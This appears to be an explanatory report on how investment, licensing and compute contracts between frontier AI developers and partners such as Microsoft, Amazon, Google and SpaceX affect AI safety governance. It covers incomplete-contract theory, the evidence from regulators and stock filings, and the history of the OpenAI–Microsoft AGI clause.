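# Investment and partnership contracts as instruments of frontier AI safety governance

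## How can a contract between companies affect AI safety?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's parent company has its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic had to find money and computing hardware elsewhere, and they got much of both from Microsoft, Amazon and Google under multi-year contracts. These contracts determine who may use the models, who earns from them, who can block a decision and who can withdraw. A few of the terms were written with safety in mind, while others affect it unintentionally. The risks range from models that help criminals break into computer networks to systems that people can no longer control. A contract is relevant to these risks if it changes what a developer trains, releases or reveals.

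### Why developers need partners

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that training a model cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Even a well-funded developer cannot buy the AI chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google design, because these companies only rent them out through their own cloud services. This makes the compute partner important to developers. A compute partner is a company that supplies data-centre capacity or chips and often invests in the developer as well.

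The sums have since grown much larger. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share sale in November 2026 at $83 a share for 980 million shares. The total was $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and about $79 billion of it was for the company itself, before fees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion in cash before the sale, but also roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, which are promises to buy computing capacity. That cash and the sale proceeds together cover about a quarter of the commitments, so customers or further investors have to supply the rest.

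### What a deal consists of

A deal like "the Microsoft deal" consists of several documents. In a share purchase agreement, the investor promises money and the company promises stock, sometimes in instalments that depend on a stated condition (milestone tranches). The company's charter, which it files with the state where it incorporates, creates the classes of stock and sets what each class may vote on. An investor rights agreement adds powers that do not come with the shares, such as access to the accounts, a seat at board meetings or a say over listed decisions. An IP licence lets the partner use models, code or research methods. A revenue share gives the partner part of the developer's sales, and a compute agreement sets how much capacity the developer will buy and at what price.

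A single company can be an AI developer's investor, licensee and cloud provider at once. According to OpenAI's (2025) October summary of its new agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, along with rights to OpenAI's models and a share of its revenue. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. FTC staff call it circular spending when a partner invests in a developer and the developer spends much of the money on the partner's cloud. One cloud company maintained publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions, but internal documents led FTC staff to think that several of the companies saw the two as linked. Assessing how much pressure an investor can apply therefore requires reading the cloud contract too.

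### Money and decisions

A cash-flow right is a claim to money, such as profit, revenue or the proceeds of a sale. A control right is a power over decisions. The owner of a small shop has both, but a contract can separate them. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied actual contracts between venture capitalists and entrepreneurs, and concluded that the distinguishing feature of such financing is that the parties can allocate cash-flow rights, board seats, votes and other control rights separately.

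Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the disclosure that US law requires before a public share sale, describes classes of stock that separate economic rights from voting power. Class N stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, has the same economic rights as ordinary Class A stock but no vote except where the law requires one. Class T stock elects a majority of the directors but has no economic rights. Non-voting stock can still be very lucrative. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly from its non-voting Anthropic stock.

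Separating votes from payoffs can affect how much risk a company takes. Finance theory has long held that some securities, such as options, tempt their issuers to gamble, because some claimants keep the gains while others absorb the losses. *Allocating voting rights under risk-shifting incentives* (Fioriti, Hernández-Chanto and Ordoñez-Calafí, 2025) points out that this result assumes that the shareholders who keep what is left after other claims also make the decisions, and it analyses what happens when votes and payoffs go to different people. So to judge the risk from an investor who would profit from a reckless release, one also needs to know whether that investor can bring the release about.

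A consent right, or veto, is a form of partial control that lets its holder block a listed decision but not initiate one. *When Should Control Be Shared?* distinguishes it from shared ownership, which can be imprecise when there are several decisions to allocate because it bundles them together. A contract can assign vetoes one decision at a time, so an investor could in principle have a veto over selling the company but not over releasing a model, or the reverse.

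### Contracts, charters, policies and laws

The two parties to a contract can change it whenever both agree, and either can waive its own rights. Nobody else needs to consent unless the contract makes them a party. In the October 2025 agreement, for instance, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider.

A company's charter is harder to change than a contract. Amending it normally takes a vote of the board and of stockholders, plus a public filing, and it binds people who buy shares later. A charter can also make a company a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have duties beyond profit. Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, describes the duty as balancing the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty legally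 allows directors to give up profit for safety, but it does not set how much weight each interest gets, so a board could balance all three and still approve a risky release.

A voluntary safety policy, in which a developer announces what tests it will run and what it will do about the results, is weaker than a contract or a law because the developer can rewrite it alone. A contract adds a modest constraint. If a developer promises an investor that it will follow its own safety policy, it needs the investor's agreement to abandon that policy. A law is stronger than both because it binds companies that never agreed to it and the parties to a contract cannot waive it.

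### Four ways a clause could restrain risk

A contract can change what a party gains from taking a risk. A capped return, for example, limits an investor's earnings, so extreme success is worth less to that investor. A contract can also give someone a veto over a training run, a release or a merger. It can limit access to models or compute. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI restricted how much computing power Microsoft could put behind a model if it used OpenAI's IP to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived. Finally, a contract can require a party to disclose information. In at least one of the partnerships that the FTC studied, the cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions.

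Each of these can also work against safety. A revenue share makes an early release more valuable to the investor. A veto over the budget can block safety research as easily as a dangerous project. Disclosure to an investor does not inform the public, and the investor may use what it learns to build a rival model. Some terms can help and harm safety at the same time. The FTC's staff found at least one developer that could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. That could delay a release by some weeks, but it guarantees that the model reaches a second set of customers immediately.

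An invented clause shows what the parts are:

> If the Evaluator finds that a new model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, the Developer shall not release the model, and the Investor may withhold its next $2 billion, until the Evaluator confirms that safeguards prevent such use.

The trigger is the event that makes the clause take effect, here a model's ability to break into networks. The verifier, here the Evaluator, decides whether the trigger has occurred. The consequence is that the release is halted and the money is delayed.

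Small changes to any part can ruin the clause. If the Developer is its own verifier, it decides whether it loses the $2 billion. If the Investor is the verifier, it can use the clause to get out of an investment it regrets. Without the withheld money, the Investor would have to go to court while the release proceeds. The Developer may also postpone the test to avoid reaching the trigger. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) raises the same worry about the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, which tied the partners' rights to the arrival of AGI.

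### What the contract leaves out

The invented clause doesn't specify how good a network's defences must be to count as "well-defended". It also doesn't specify what happens if the Developer never releases the model but lets thousands of copies work inside the company, or if the ability appears only after release, when a customer connects the model to better tools. A longer clause would close some of these gaps and leave others, and economists have a theory about what happens when a contract has gaps.

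*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as the right to decide in the cases that the contract leaves open. In its simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of books from a printer. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants another print run, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the printing press then decides whether to print more.

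The formal model has two firms and two dates. At date 0 the managers sign a contract and then make investments, a₁ and a₂, that are specific to the relationship. At date 1 someone chooses how to use each firm's assets, q₁ and q₂. Manager 1's benefit is B₁[a₁, φ₁(q₁, q₂)], where φ₁ summarises how both firms' choices affect firm 1, and manager 2's benefit has the same form. The managers can observe all of this, but they cannot put it in the date-0 contract because the choices of q are too complex to describe in advance and a court could not verify the investments or the benefits. The contract can therefore only assign ownership of the assets. At date 1 the situation becomes clear and the managers bargain. Whoever the owner is, they agree on the q that is best for them jointly, given what they have already invested. But the owner gets more of the gain, because the owner can refuse. Each manager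 foresees this at date 0, so ownership affects how they invest.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Years later, the mine switches to high-ash coal, which is cheap to dig but costly to burn. The contract permits this. The plant can pay the mine to switch back, but the price is high because there is no other mine nearby. Economists call this problem hold-up. A developer that has tuned its software to one partner's chips is in a similar position to the plant. A partner that has built data centres for one developer faces a milder version of the problem, since it may be able to resell the capacity. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the theory to AI software partnerships, where the contract may cover the current integration but not what happens if the larger firm launches a competing feature.

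Investors enter with Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*. Their entrepreneur has no money and cares about more than money; their investor has plenty and cares about nothing else. Suppose that delaying a release by a year would cost the investor $3 billion, and that the delay is worth $5 billion to a founder who wants the safety work done properly. Taken together, the two are better off waiting. If the investor controls the decision, though, the release goes ahead, because the founder does not have $3 billion with which to buy the delay. Giving the founder control fixes this case and creates another problem, since the investor may then doubt that it will ever see a return and refuse to invest. (Nothing in the theory makes the founder the cautious one. A founder may care just as much about being first.)

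Under some assumptions, the best arrangement gives the investor control only in bad times. Hart finds support for this in the venture contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, where an investor might gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. A safety clause that shifts power when a model becomes dangerous has the same structure. Accountants have settled ways of measuring earnings, and a judge can read the result, but no measure of whether a model is dangerous is as settled. A safety trigger therefore leaves much more for whoever holds the residual rights to decide.

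### The people outside the deal

All of this theory is about what is best for the people who sign the contract. Most of the people an AI accident would harm do not sign it, which is the central difficulty with using contracts for safety.

Suppose that releasing a model immediately is worth $4 billion more to a developer and its investor than delaying, but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, of which the two companies would bear $1 billion through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the other $9 billion. If the Evaluator in the invented clause orders a halt, the companies are $3 billion better off waiving the clause and can split the gain, while society as a whole is $6 billion worse off. The smooth renegotiation that makes Grossman and Hart's managers efficient removes the safeguard here.

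*Delegation Rights* (2026) reaches a related result in a formal model of AI agents that operate users' accounts on online platforms. When the platform or third parties bear some of the harm, the private incentive to invest in safety falls below the social one, even under a regime that eases hold-up. The paper proposes that the agent keep its freedom only while it meets a verifiable risk standard, so this remedy also depends heavily on the verifier.

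A safety clause is therefore most likely to hold if at least one signatory still wants it enforced when it applies. An investor may want this to protect its reputation. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that large asset managers and pension funds have trillions at stake in frontier AI. A fund invested across the whole economy would bear some of the damage that an investor in a single company could ignore. The parties could also give a nonprofit or an independent trustee the power to refuse a waiver of the clause. Without such an incentive or safeguard, outsiders depend on the signatories' goodwill, because people generally cannot sue to enforce a contract they did not sign.

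### The main relationships

According to the FTC, the publicly reported investments by January 2025 were $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. The newest of the main partners is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also builds AI. Anthropic will pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years for computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. According to its share-sale filing, excerpted in Willison (2026), SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity.

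| Developer and partner | Since | Kind of deal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 2019 | Investment, IP licence, revenue share, compute | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Google | 2023 | Investment in non-voting stock, compute | FTC |
| Anthropic and Amazon | 2023 | Investment in non-voting stock, compute | FTC |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | May 2026 | Compute | Bloomberg |

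## How much of these contracts can the public see?

The public can read the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in 2019, which the companies have since replaced more than once. It knows most of the other clauses that bear on safety only from descriptions in company announcements, leaks to reporters, competition inquiries, court exhibits and stock-market filings. These descriptions vary a lot in quality.

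A description of a contract is more trustworthy if its writer had access to the contract and would face consequences for errors. The description also needs to be recent, because the companies often renegotiate, and precise, because a safety clause can fail on one detail, such as who verifies that its triggering condition has been met. Few available sources do well on all four criteria.

### Announcements and leaks

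The people who write a company's announcements know the contract and choose what to mention. OpenAI's summary of its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft is a good source for the terms it lists, since a false statement about a $135 billion stake would get both companies in trouble, but it reveals little about the rest of the agreement. Announcements can omit large commitments. Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, the companies didn't disclose this until January 2023. For almost two years, anyone who relied on announcements would have understated Microsoft's commitment by as much as two-thirds.

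Executives sometimes reveal more in interviews. The FTC quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in November 2023 that Microsoft had all the rights, people, computing power and data it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Outsiders could infer from this that the IP licence was broad, but not whether it covered a model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release.

Leaks fill some of the gaps, but readers usually can't tell whether an unnamed source has read the contract or only heard about it. At least one important leak proved accurate. Reporters wrote that the cloud companies shared in the developers' revenue, and FTC staff later confirmed from internal documents that several partnerships worked this way. Press reports were also the main public source on the developers' early cloud commitments. By January 2025, they had reported that OpenAI's commitments were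 in the "billions" and that Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. Leaks like these are fair evidence that a term exists and of its rough size, but they are weak evidence of its wording, so they can't show, for example, what a developer would owe if it paused training for safety reasons.

### The FTC study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the FTC to order companies to hand over documents even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic. It was studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024.

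The FTC ordered the companies to hand over the agreements, including side letters, and their internal analyses of them. It also asked about each company's influence over its partner's decisions to start, launch or discontinue products, which would include model releases. FTC staff therefore had access to much of the evidence that someone studying safety would want.

The published report contains much less than staff found. To protect trade secrets, staff combined or anonymised their findings, so a typical one concerns "at least one" partnership, and many of the quotations are redacted. The report does show what kinds of rights existed. The cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue and the developers' circular spending. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted and to get exclusive or equal access to products. Staff noted that the companies had used their consultation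 rights to different extents, but did not say which had used them most.

The report reveals most about technology transfer. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One respondent called engineers who worked inside the partner company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a temporary measure until its own models could compete. This matters for safety because a developer's voluntary safety policy does not bind a partner that learns to build similar models, unless the contract applies the policy to the partner too. The report does not establish whether any of the contracts did this.

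The anonymity is a serious limitation because it matters whether a cloud company with advance notice of important decisions is partnered with OpenAI, whose largest investor had vetoes, or Anthropic, whose cloud partners held non-voting stock. Staff also cautioned that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and two commissioners dissented in part when the agency released it (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The report is strong evidence that these kinds of rights existed in 2024, but weak evidence of who holds which right today.

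### The UK merger decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) names the companies in its decisions, so the decisions are more useful than the FTC report for studying a particular deal. The CMA can review a deal as a merger if one company gains enough control over another and the businesses are large enough in the UK. The lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to materially affect a company's policy, meaning how it behaves in the market, including its strategic direction. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. A move from one level to a higher one can also count as a merger.

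The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concerns whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days with Microsoft's support. It concluded that Microsoft had not gained de facto control. Microsoft had a high level of influence, but OpenAI had found other investors, made deals against Microsoft's interests and, in January 2025, won more freedom to buy computing capacity elsewhere.

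In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no right to appoint a director. It could consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice.

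The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) explains that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the two companies together did not reach a 25 percent share of supply of any product or service. The deal was therefore outside the CMA's powers whatever rights Amazon held, so the decision is not evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

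All three decisions have gaps where the companies asked for deletions. One sentence mentions "a right" that Microsoft has, but the rest is blank. Readers can work out some other deleted details from published information. The CMA deleted the size of Microsoft's 2021 investment but left in the $1 billion from 2019, the $10 billion from 2023 and the $13 billion total, so the 2021 investment was $2 billion. A shorter CMA summary also describes a right that the full Amazon decision omits. Anthropic had to notify Amazon of a potential change of control early enough for Amazon to make a counteroffer.

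Even a regulator may not know that a document exists. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed the first version of the side letter containing Google's consultation rights. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

Companies' statements to regulators are not always reliable either. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not exercise even material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. Microsoft contradicted the first statement. In September 2024 OpenAI made a further submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its potential levers. The published version omits the names of the inputs. OpenAI's statement about safety work may well be true (the CMA also says that OpenAI decides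 which models to develop), but OpenAI made it while arguing that it was independent.

These findings do not show whether a partnership made AI development safer, because the test measures how much one company can steer another but not in which direction. A partner with great influence could use it to delay a dangerous release or to hurry one along, while a partner with none would not change how careful the developer is. The test could also miss an effective safety clause, since a narrow power to stop one kind of training run might not amount to influence over commercial strategy. Nor did the CMA reach a conclusion about competition. It wrote in the Microsoft decision that its lack of jurisdiction was not a finding that there were no competition concerns.

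### Exhibits from Musk's lawsuit

Co-founder Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The parties usually keep most of them confidential, but a document normally becomes public once a party attaches it to a court filing or uses it at trial, unless the judge seals it.

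*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 2019 agreement between the two companies became public as a trial exhibit, and that its 36 pages include the definition of AGI on which some of Microsoft's rights depended. This is the best kind of evidence, because it is the wording both companies accepted and neither wrote it with the public in mind. However, the 2019 terms had stopped governing the partnership by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The CMA lists two agreements from 2019, one on joint development and one on the partnership's structure, and records that new versions replaced them in March 2021 and again in January 2023.

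The lawsuit also produced emails, memos and sworn testimony. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of which became public shortly before the trial. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions", and Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that this right covered OpenAI's later restructuring. The memo was written at the time, the testimony was given under oath, and they come from opposite sides of the contract, so together they are strong evidence for the clause even without its text.

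Musk's lawyers chose many of these documents to support his claims, and GeekWire calls the result a partial record. An authentic document can still mislead if the reply to it is missing. The public versions also redact some details, including the cost of a computing deal that Microsoft rejected in 2017 and the names of people it considered for OpenAI's board in 2023.

The exhibits are useful for checking other sources. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had no decisive role in choosing OpenAI's new board in November 2023, but redacted part of its explanation. The text messages in GeekWire show Nadella and a colleague flatly rejecting candidates, which looks like a veto. They also show that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, who joined the board anyway. The CMA's conclusion still holds, but it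 gives little idea of how closely Microsoft was involved.

### Stock-market filings

Before selling shares to the public, companies file a disclosure called an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. The filing is reliable mainly because people who bought the shares can sue the company if the final version contains an important falsehood or omission, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

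The SEC's rule on exhibits, Item 601 of Regulation S-K, also requires the company to file its material contracts. The rule exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, unless the business substantially depends on them, as with a contract for most of the supplies it needs. It also generally doesn't exempt contracts with shareholders named in the filing. A frontier developer's main cloud and investment agreements could fall into either of these non-exempt categories.

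A company may redact a term from a filed contract if the term is not material and the company treats it as private or confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission beforehand. It must mark where it has cut something, and SEC staff can ask for the complete text and challenge the cuts. "Material" here means important to a reasonable investor, so a term that matters for safety may not be material. For example, a cloud contract might allow the supplier to see a model's safety tests before hosting it. If this right cost little and was unlikely to delay sales, the company could argue that investors don't need to know about it, even if the public wanted to know.

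*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, including investor terms that let Google make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets and cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent. The exhibits also cover part of its compute financing, $42 billion in notes from the chip company Broadcom that pay Anthropic's chip rent. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares.

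Anthropic's IPO filing replaced vague press figures for its cloud contracts with exact minimums. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them as $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. The totals are reliable, but judging how easily Anthropic could slow down also requires knowing the terms on delay, resale and termination.

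The other party to a contract can also disclose it. Amazon's quarterly report lists $18 billion invested in Anthropic, as EconoTimes notes. SpaceX's S-1 describes the data-centre capacity it leases to Anthropic, and is especially useful because accounts of that lease conflict. This works less well for OpenAI. Its agreement with Microsoft is vital to OpenAI, but Microsoft had revenue of about $245 billion in its 2024 financial year and could more easily treat a single partnership as immaterial.

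OpenAI may soon have to disclose more itself. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 and had not decided when to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The SEC reviews such drafts in private, and the company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI does not appear to have published it yet. When it does, it will probably have to file its current agreement with Microsoft, with some redactions.

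Until then, the best evidence for the main clauses is as follows.

| Clause | Best available source | Full text public? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, 2019 version | Trial exhibit | Yes, but no longer in force |
| AGI and IP terms, October 2025 version | OpenAI's summary | Apparently not |
| Cap on Microsoft's return | FTC, citing OpenAI and press reports | Apparently not |
| Microsoft's approval of major decisions | OpenAI memo and testimony, in GeekWire | Apparently not |
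| Anthropic's non-voting stock | Anthropic's charter and S-1 | Yes |
| Amazon's and Google's consultation rights | CMA | Only a description with deletions |
| Google's revenue conditions and Amazon's 12 percent limit | S-1 exhibits, in Rijo | At least in part |
| Anthropic's cloud commitments | Amended S-1, in Sean | Totals are; contracts may be redacted |
| Anthropic's lease from SpaceX | SpaceX's S-1 | At least a description |

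## What did the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft do, and why was it dropped?

From 2019, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained an AGI clause that would end some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI as the contract defined it. The original clause gave Microsoft, which funded much of OpenAI's research, rights only to pre-AGI technology. The companies weakened the clause in October 2025 and apparently removed it in April 2026, in a deal that was mostly about cloud services.

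### The clause before October 2025

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI explained that it needed money for computing power but that building a product would change its focus. In the announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The word "pre-AGI" kept AGI itself out of the licence.

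The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI took the phrase almost unchanged from its 2018 charter, which sets out its mission. The charter uses "systems" where the contract uses "a system", a difference that could have mattered in a dispute. A dozen specialised programs might together outperform people at most work, but the contract seems to require a single system that can. Willison points out that an agreement whose terms depend on the arrival of AGI needs a more concrete definition than a mission statement does.

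OpenAI's board had the authority to decide whether AGI had arrived. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes this authority as the board's alone, and Fortune (2025) also reports that nobody outside OpenAI had a say. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. Ticong relies on press reports from July 2025, so this account probably describes the January 2023 version. How the intermediate version, from March 2021, treated AGI is not public.

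According to Ticong, the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Microsoft therefore depended on OpenAI for the technology, and OpenAI also decided when Microsoft's access would end.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the 2023 agreement contained a financial test for AGI, which later coverage called "sufficient AGI". According to the summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, which was about $100 billion according to the documents.

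Accounts differ on how this test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats it as an additional requirement, so that a system would have to outperform people at most work and also meet the profit target. Ticong treats it as an alternative, so that either a board declaration or the profit threshold could end Microsoft's access. The board would have kept its full discretion under Ticong's reading, but under The Decoder's it could not have declared AGI in 2025 merely because a new model impressed it.

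The word "able" is also open to dispute. OpenAI could have claimed that a new model was capable of earning $100 billion long before it earned that much, and Microsoft could have insisted on actual earnings. OpenAI was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test required actual profits, the clause was unlikely to take effect before the 2030s. The Decoder also reports that a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That contradicts Ticong's account, and if the source was right, the clause was much weaker in its last years than most commentary assumed.

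The exhibits from Musk's lawsuit make the size of the test plausible but do not confirm that the test existed. The closest evidence among them is a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which California Insider describes. It put Microsoft's target redemption amount, the total that Microsoft could receive under its capped investment, at $92 billion. This is close to $100 billion, and other early investors also had claims, so it supports The Information's figure for the investors' maximum. However, California Insider's account of the memo does not connect the amount to AGI.

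According to the same memo, the target was to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the AGI test was tied to that target, its threshold would have doubled in less than four years.

A profit test is useful because accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor safety trigger. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising with a model that nobody would call generally intelligent, while a model that could do great damage might never earn anything. Tying the threshold to the investors' maximum return also meant that Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay it in full.

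### October 2025: an expert panel and a longer licence

The agreement of 28 October 2025, which accompanied OpenAI's recapitalisation, changed who decided whether AGI had been reached and the consequences of that decision. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's summary of the agreement does not define AGI or mention the profit test. Under the process described in the summary, the panel could act only after a declaration, so OpenAI could avoid the panel's review by never making one.

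Little else is public about the panel. On BG2's podcast episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, recorded that week, host Brad Gerstner told Altman and Nadella that, as he understood it, they would select a "jury" that had to decide fairly quickly. Neither man corrected him, and both called the process a good one. TechRadar noted that it was unclear who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and how they would decide. Neither company appears to have named a member before the clause ended, and the panel would have had nothing to verify, since OpenAI never declared AGI.

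If the panel had verified AGI, several of Microsoft's rights would have ended:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP;
- the exclusive position of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as the place where other companies' software could connect to OpenAI's models;
- its share of OpenAI's revenue;
- its rights to research IP, meaning the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models.

Microsoft's rights to research IP would have ended after 2030 in any case. They covered models OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, so Microsoft had a claim to some systems the public would never see. They did not cover a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its architecture or the code for running it, which Microsoft held under its other IP rights and would have kept.

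Microsoft would also have kept its licence to models and products through 2032, and from October 2025 this licence included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI's summary does not specify the guardrails or who would judge whether they were appropriate. Including post-AGI models was the most important change in the clause's history, because the 2019 terms had excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. After this change, a declaration of AGI would mainly have affected exclusivity, research methods and money.

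The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. The earlier ban may already have been less effective by then. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again* notes that Microsoft was already "sort-of" doing this under the name "superintelligence". Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft had its own frontier models by June 2026.

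Compute thresholds replaced the ban. They limited the size of any model that Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's IP. OpenAI said only that the thresholds were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The thresholds would not have applied to a model that Microsoft built without OpenAI's IP, however large or dangerous it was. This suggests that they were meant to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's own methods to overtake it.

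A limit like this can become tighter as the industry grows. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company's new model was the first it had trained on more than 100,000 chips. Without knowing the number, nobody outside the two companies can tell how close Microsoft came to the limit. Going by the wording of OpenAI's summary, the thresholds would have lapsed when OpenAI declared AGI, while Microsoft's research rights and revenue share would have lasted until the panel verified it. A declaration would therefore have released Microsoft from the limit before OpenAI gained anything.

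### 2026: a reassurance and then a removal

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement the same day (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft said their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. Microsoft also kept its exclusive licence, and Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" access to the models, in which the service answers each request without remembering earlier ones. The companies said their agreements had always allowed collaborations like the one with Amazon.

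Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement after all. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, attributes the change to Microsoft's concern that OpenAI's plan to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud could violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks.

Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, which The Decoder reports had been 20 percent. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at an unchanged percentage but up to a total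 cap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that this share is also 20 percent, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

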